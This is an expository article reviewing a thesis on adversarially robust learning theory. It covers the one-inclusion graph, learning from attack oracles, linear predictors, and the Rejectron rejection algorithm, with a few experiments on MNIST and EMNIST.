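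Blum and colleagues suggest training a network for radius 2r, removing the training examples on which it is robust at that radius, and training the next network on the rest. They leave open whether adversarial training keeps making progress on the remaining examples. The resulting cascade also has to verify that a network gives the same label throughout a region, which is hard for large networks.

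### The experiments

Montasser tested β-RoBoost on linear classifiers, where verification is easy because robustness depends only on an input's distance from a flat boundary. He compared a single linear support vector machine, a standard method for finding such a boundary, with a cascade of two. One dataset was a synthetic pair of interlocking half-moons. The other was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The adversary could move inputs by a fixed Euclidean distance, smaller than the smallest distance between examples of different classes.

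| Data | Radius | Robust accuracy, one classifier | Robust accuracy, cascade of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most relevant to the theory, because the single classifier starts below one half. But the code printed in the thesis for that row appears to undercount errors. It counts a first-round error only when an input lies more than one radius on the wrong side of the first boundary. Under the cascade's rule, the adversary can force a wrong answer for any input on the wrong side by pushing it further from the boundary. The 70.12% may therefore be too high. The comparison is also weak evidence about neural networks, because a cascade of two linear classifiers can represent boundaries that a single one cannot, and Montasser did not compare the cascade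 with adversarial training.

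## What the learner must know about the perturbations

RERM, the wrapper and β-RoBoost all need a description of the perturbation set U. For some adversaries, nobody can write one down. For example, a program cannot search the set of "all images that look the same to a person". Chapters 4 and 7 to 10 cover what a learner can achieve with different amounts of information about U, from a complete description to none.

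### Knowing the whole perturbation set

Most robust learners, including adversarial training, RERM and the votes built on RERM, use U only around their training examples. Montasser calls such learners local and constructs a problem on which all of them fail.

The inputs come in pairs, one positive and one negative, with a third point between them. Every member of H labels the paired inputs correctly, and H contains every possible labeling of the middle points. In each pair, the adversary can move exactly one input to the middle point, and a coin flip decides in advance which one. A learner that knows all of U needs no data, because it can give each middle point the label of the input that the adversary can move there.

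A local learner gets information about a pair only if one of the pair's inputs is in the training data. If the distribution is uniform over 3m pairs, m training examples miss at least two thirds of them. For each missing pair, the learner has to guess the label of the middle point. The guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess causes a robust error on one of the two inputs. The learner's expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, however large m is.

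This H has infinite VC dimension, because its predictors can label infinitely many middle points in every possible way. The failure cannot occur when d is finite, because the 2026 proofs show that bagging, which is a local learner, succeeds for every such class. Learning these classes therefore doesn't require knowing all of U, though knowing it may reduce the number of examples needed.

A strong adversary can make a class with infinite VC dimension easy to learn. One of Montasser's examples uses flat boundaries in a space with infinitely many features, where the adversary may change all but p of the features arbitrarily. A boundary that depends on any of the changeable features can't be robust, so the learner ignores those features and needs only on the order of p examples.

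### A graph of all datasets

To find a near-optimal learner for any H and U, Montasser adapts the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. Each vertex of the new graph is a dataset of n labeled examples that some member of H fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in a single example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both into the same input z.

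Each edge represents a case in which the learner has the n − 1 shared examples and must classify z, which could have come from either of the two differing examples. Suppose we direct the edge, and the learner predicts the label from the dataset the edge points to. Directing every edge then defines a complete learner.

The directions also bound how often this learner errs. When each of the n examples in any dataset serves in turn as the test example, the learner can fail only on examples where some edge points away from the dataset. If no dataset has more than q such examples, the expected robust risk with n − 1 training examples is at most q/n. Montasser's learner uses the directions that make q as small as possible.

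The classical graph would not work here. It is built from the training inputs and the one test input, so two perturbations of the same x could produce different graphs and therefore different predictions. Montasser's graph contains every possible dataset, so the directions of its edges do not depend on what the adversary does.

With 2n − 1 examples, the learner's worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times what any other learner achieves with n examples. The proof uses the other learner to choose directions for the graph's edges, based on which examples that other learner usually gets right when they are missing from its training sample. The learner is useful for proofs but not in practice, because the graph is infinite whenever the set of inputs is infinite.

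The graph also gives an exact condition for robust learning. Let D_U be the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has this property: however its edges are directed, at least one dataset has edges pointing away at n/3 or more of its examples. H is robustly learnable if and only if D_U is finite. In the realizable setting, learning requires at least on the order of D_U/ε examples, and Montasser's upper bound exceeds this only by logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence.

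D_U is hard to work with because its definition refers to every possible choice of directions. The thesis repeats three conjectures about D_U from *Adversarially Robust Learning*, the 2022 paper this chapter is based on.

Conjecture 4.3 is that D_U is at most a constant times d. Montasser proved it in August 2026 using the bagging analysis. At a fixed error, any learner needs on the order of D_U examples, but bagging needs only on the order of d, so D_U cannot be much larger than d.

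Conjecture 4.1 proposes a simpler replacement that involves no directions, the full-degree dimension. This is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph contains only datasets that have an edge at each of their examples. It equals the VC dimension when the adversary can change nothing. If the conjecture is true, this dimension would determine the number of examples needed, up to factors that depend only on ε and δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed this as an open problem in September 2026. Their bound covers the worst U for a given H, while the conjecture concerns each pair of H and U.

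Conjecture 4.2 is about an older candidate, the robust shattering dimension. This is the largest number of pairs of inputs, with the two inputs in each pair sharing a perturbation, for which H can robustly realize every choice of one input from each pair when the first input is always labeled positive and the second negative. Learning requires at least on the order of this many examples. Montasser conjectures that the dimension can stay bounded while D_U grows without limit, in which case it would not determine what is learnable. The evidence is an analogy with learning more than two labels, where Brukhim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar quantity, the Natarajan dimension, fails in this way. The conjecture appears to be open.

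### Learning from successful attacks

Someone who can't describe U may still be able to run attacks. A perfect attack oracle takes a predictor and a labeled example, and either returns a perturbation that fools the predictor or confirms that none exists. Oracles are modular, so to defend against both rotations and pixel noise, for example, one can build an oracle for each and call them in turn.

Montasser combines the oracle with an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its predictor after each mistake. His algorithm CycleRobust goes through the training set and attacks the current predictor on every example. Whenever an attack succeeds, it gives the perturbation to the online learner with the label of the original example. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack, which means the predictor is correct on every perturbation of every training example.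 CycleRobust therefore serves the same purpose as RERM but doesn't need a description of U.

The Littlestone dimension of H, written L here, limits the number of corrections. It can be described by a game in which an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The opponent may continue as long as some member of H agrees with all the labels declared so far, and L is the number of rounds the opponent can always force. Formally, L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which the labels along every path from the root agree with some member of H. The best online learner makes at most L mistakes on data that a member of H labels perfectly.

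For 1,024 cut-off rules on a line, L is 10, because the opponent can keep naming the middle of the remaining range. CycleRobust needs at most ten corrections in this case, no matter how many perturbations each input has. In general, it needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε training examples and L attack calls per example. At most L examples determine the final predictor, so a form of the compression argument used for the thesis's first vote also applies.

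But L can be far larger than d. With a cut-off at every real number, d is still 1 and L is infinite, because the opponent can halve the range forever. Montasser shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on L. For every H, he constructs a distribution on which any learner can be forced to make at least

½ · log₂(T − 1)

attack calls, where T is the largest number of cut-off rules that H contains in disguise, meaning that some members of H behave like cut-offs on some sequence of inputs. T is infinite whenever L is. Robust learning with a perfect attack oracle is therefore possible exactly when L is finite.

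In this construction, the learner knows the distribution of unaltered inputs completely, so more data would not help. It doesn't know which of about T perturbation sets the adversary is using, and it can learn this only through attacks. With 1,025 cut-offs, the lower bound is 5 calls. The lower bound grows in proportion to L for cut-off rules, but for a general class it is only about log log L calls. Montasser leaves open whether every class needs on the order of L calls.

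When L is finite but much larger than d, a learner would ideally need only as many examples as d requires. The thesis achieves a sample size that depends only on d and d* by replacing RERM with CycleRobust in its first vote. However, this requires a number of attack calls proportional to L times 2 raised to a power of order d²d*²·log²d*, where d²d*² is already 81 for d = d* = 3. Montasser's 2026 paper reduces the number of calls to L times a polynomial in d and d*, because bagging calls RERM far less often.

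All these results are for the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the thesis gives an algorithm that makes about m² calls for m examples but guarantees only twice the best robust risk plus ε. To compete with the best robust risk itself, the thesis uses a number of calls exponential in m.

### When attacks can miss

A perfect attack oracle is usually intractable. Practical attacks, such as the gradient search used in adversarial training, can miss a perturbation that exists. For these attacks, Montasser changes the goal to low future error against the same attack.

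The learner attacks its current predictor on fresh examples, corrects it whenever an attack succeeds, and outputs a predictor that has survived a long enough run of attacks. If some member of H withstands the attack completely, this takes on the order of L·log(L/δ)/ε examples and as many attack calls. The attack may be random, but it must not change over time. A stronger attack could still defeat the predictor.

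A learner that can keep updating after release gets a guarantee even against attackers that change. If each successful attack reveals the altered input and its true label, and some member of H has robust risk zero, then every success is a mistake by the online learner, so no attacker can succeed more than L times in total. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it requires someone to notice each success and supply the right label. It would suit a spam filter better than a system where a single error is catastrophic.

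### Linear predictors

Chapter 8 applies correction by attacks to linear predictors (flat boundaries) in p-dimensional space. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite over the real numbers, but Montasser assumes that b bits are enough to write down the weights and inputs. The algorithm has a separation oracle for U instead of a general attack oracle. Given x and z, the separation oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a flat boundary between z and U(x).

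The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which finds a point in a convex region by repeatedly cutting away space outside it. An inner search looks for a perturbation that the current predictor gets wrong. Each one it finds rules out part of the space of possible weights, and an outer search continues in what remains. After on the order of p²b outer steps, the algorithm has a predictor that is right on every perturbation of the training data, if one exists. U(x) need not be convex, because if all of U(x) lies on one side of a flat boundary, so does every point between those perturbations.

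The requirement on U is close to minimal, because Montasser proves that anyone who can efficiently check whether a linear predictor is robust on an example can also build an approximate separation oracle. He also gives an efficient algorithm for data in which each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, if the adversary moves inputs within a ball of a standard norm. The algorithm's guarantee holds at a slightly smaller radius than the one at which the true predictor is robust.

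According to the thesis, removing the dependence on b would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, even for ordinary learning of linear predictors. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes does not depend on the length of the numbers. Whether one exists was an open problem in 2023.

### Seeing the test inputs first

In Chapter 9, the learner knows U and receives a batch of n altered, unlabeled test inputs before classifying any of them. It picks a member of H that labels the training data robustly and gives each test input z the same label as every original that the adversary could have turned into z. The prediction on z is then also the prediction on the unknown original, so ordinary VC theory applies to the originals.

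The error on the batch is at most about d·log(2n)/n, plus a confidence term, if some member of H is perfectly robust at twice the adversary's radius. In 2023 this bound improved on the known bounds for learning without the batch, but the 2026 proofs removed that advantage and need robustness only at the original radius. The learner still has the benefits of being proper and of tolerating an adversary that also alters the training inputs, but not their labels.

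### Rejecting inputs instead of restricting the adversary

Chapter 10 drops U. It is based on a 2020 paper by Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, in which the adversary may submit any test inputs. The learner again sees the test batch in advance, and it may refuse to classify some inputs. Its predictions are now compared with the true label of the submitted input, not the label of an original, unperturbed input. The learner aims to make few errors on the batch while rejecting few fresh inputs from the training distribution.

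Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a predictor h on n labeled examples. It then looks for another member c of H that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs it has not yet rejected. Because h and c fit the training data equally well, Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats this until no such c exists.

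In the realizable setting, the true labeling is a member of H that agrees with h on the training data. So when Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that h mislabels make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The resulting rejection rule uses about 1/ε members of H and rejects none of the n training examples. VC theory then limits the share of ordinary inputs it rejects to d/(εn), up to logarithms. Setting ε to √(d/n) makes both the error rate and the rejection rate of order √(d/n), up to logarithms.

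For d = 10 and a target of 1%, this requires on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for bagging with a known U (ignoring constants and logarithms). A matching lower bound shows that the square root is unavoidable in general. To see why, suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly over n possibilities, of which d unknown ones are positive. A training set of n examples misses about 37% of the possibilities. The adversary draws its batch evenly from √(dn) of these possibilities, including all the positive ones. About √(d/n) of the unseen inputs in the batch are positive, and the learner cannot tell them from the rest. If it accepts the unseen inputs in the batch, it errs on about 0.37·√(d/n) of the batch, and if it rejects them, it rejects about the same share of ordinary inputs.

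The guarantee does not limit how much of the test batch Rejectron rejects. If every test input is adversarial, Rejectron may reject nearly all of them. For photographs with faint noise, which a person could easily classify correctly, that is a much weaker result than robust classification. The error rate in the theory is also a share of the whole batch, so it could be low even if most of the few accepted inputs were misclassified. The experiments use the stricter measure, the error rate among accepted inputs.

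In one experiment on handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, the adversary found letters that a classifier got wrong and filled much of the test set with copies of them, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data when to abstain, erred on 76.78% of the adversarial test examples it accepted.

The design makes such a failure almost certain. A classifier that judges each image separately will treat the copies much like the original, so once it accepts an image it misclassifies, the adversary can raise its error rate by adding copies. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often SelectiveNet would fail on inputs not chosen to defeat it. Rejectron sees the whole batch, where many copies of one image form a dense cluster. If some c agrees with h on the training data but not on the cluster, Rejectron rejects the cluster.

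The computational bottleneck is finding c, which requires running ERM on data in which the test inputs carry the opposite of h's labels. This is intractable for many classes. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) credits a 2024 paper with the first complete efficient algorithms for this kind of learning, now called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. These algorithms build on methods for an apparently easier task, in which the learner accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces PQ learning to that task, so an efficient algorithm for accepting or rejecting the whole distribution also yields one that rejects individual inputs.

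*Learning When to Stop* (2026) also uses Rejectron beyond classification, in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's decisions and may face situations the expert's recordings do not cover. The system runs Rejectron at every step and stops at the first situation it rejects. The guarantee assumes a number of recordings that grows with the square of the number of steps, because the permitted error at each step has to shrink as the task gets longer.
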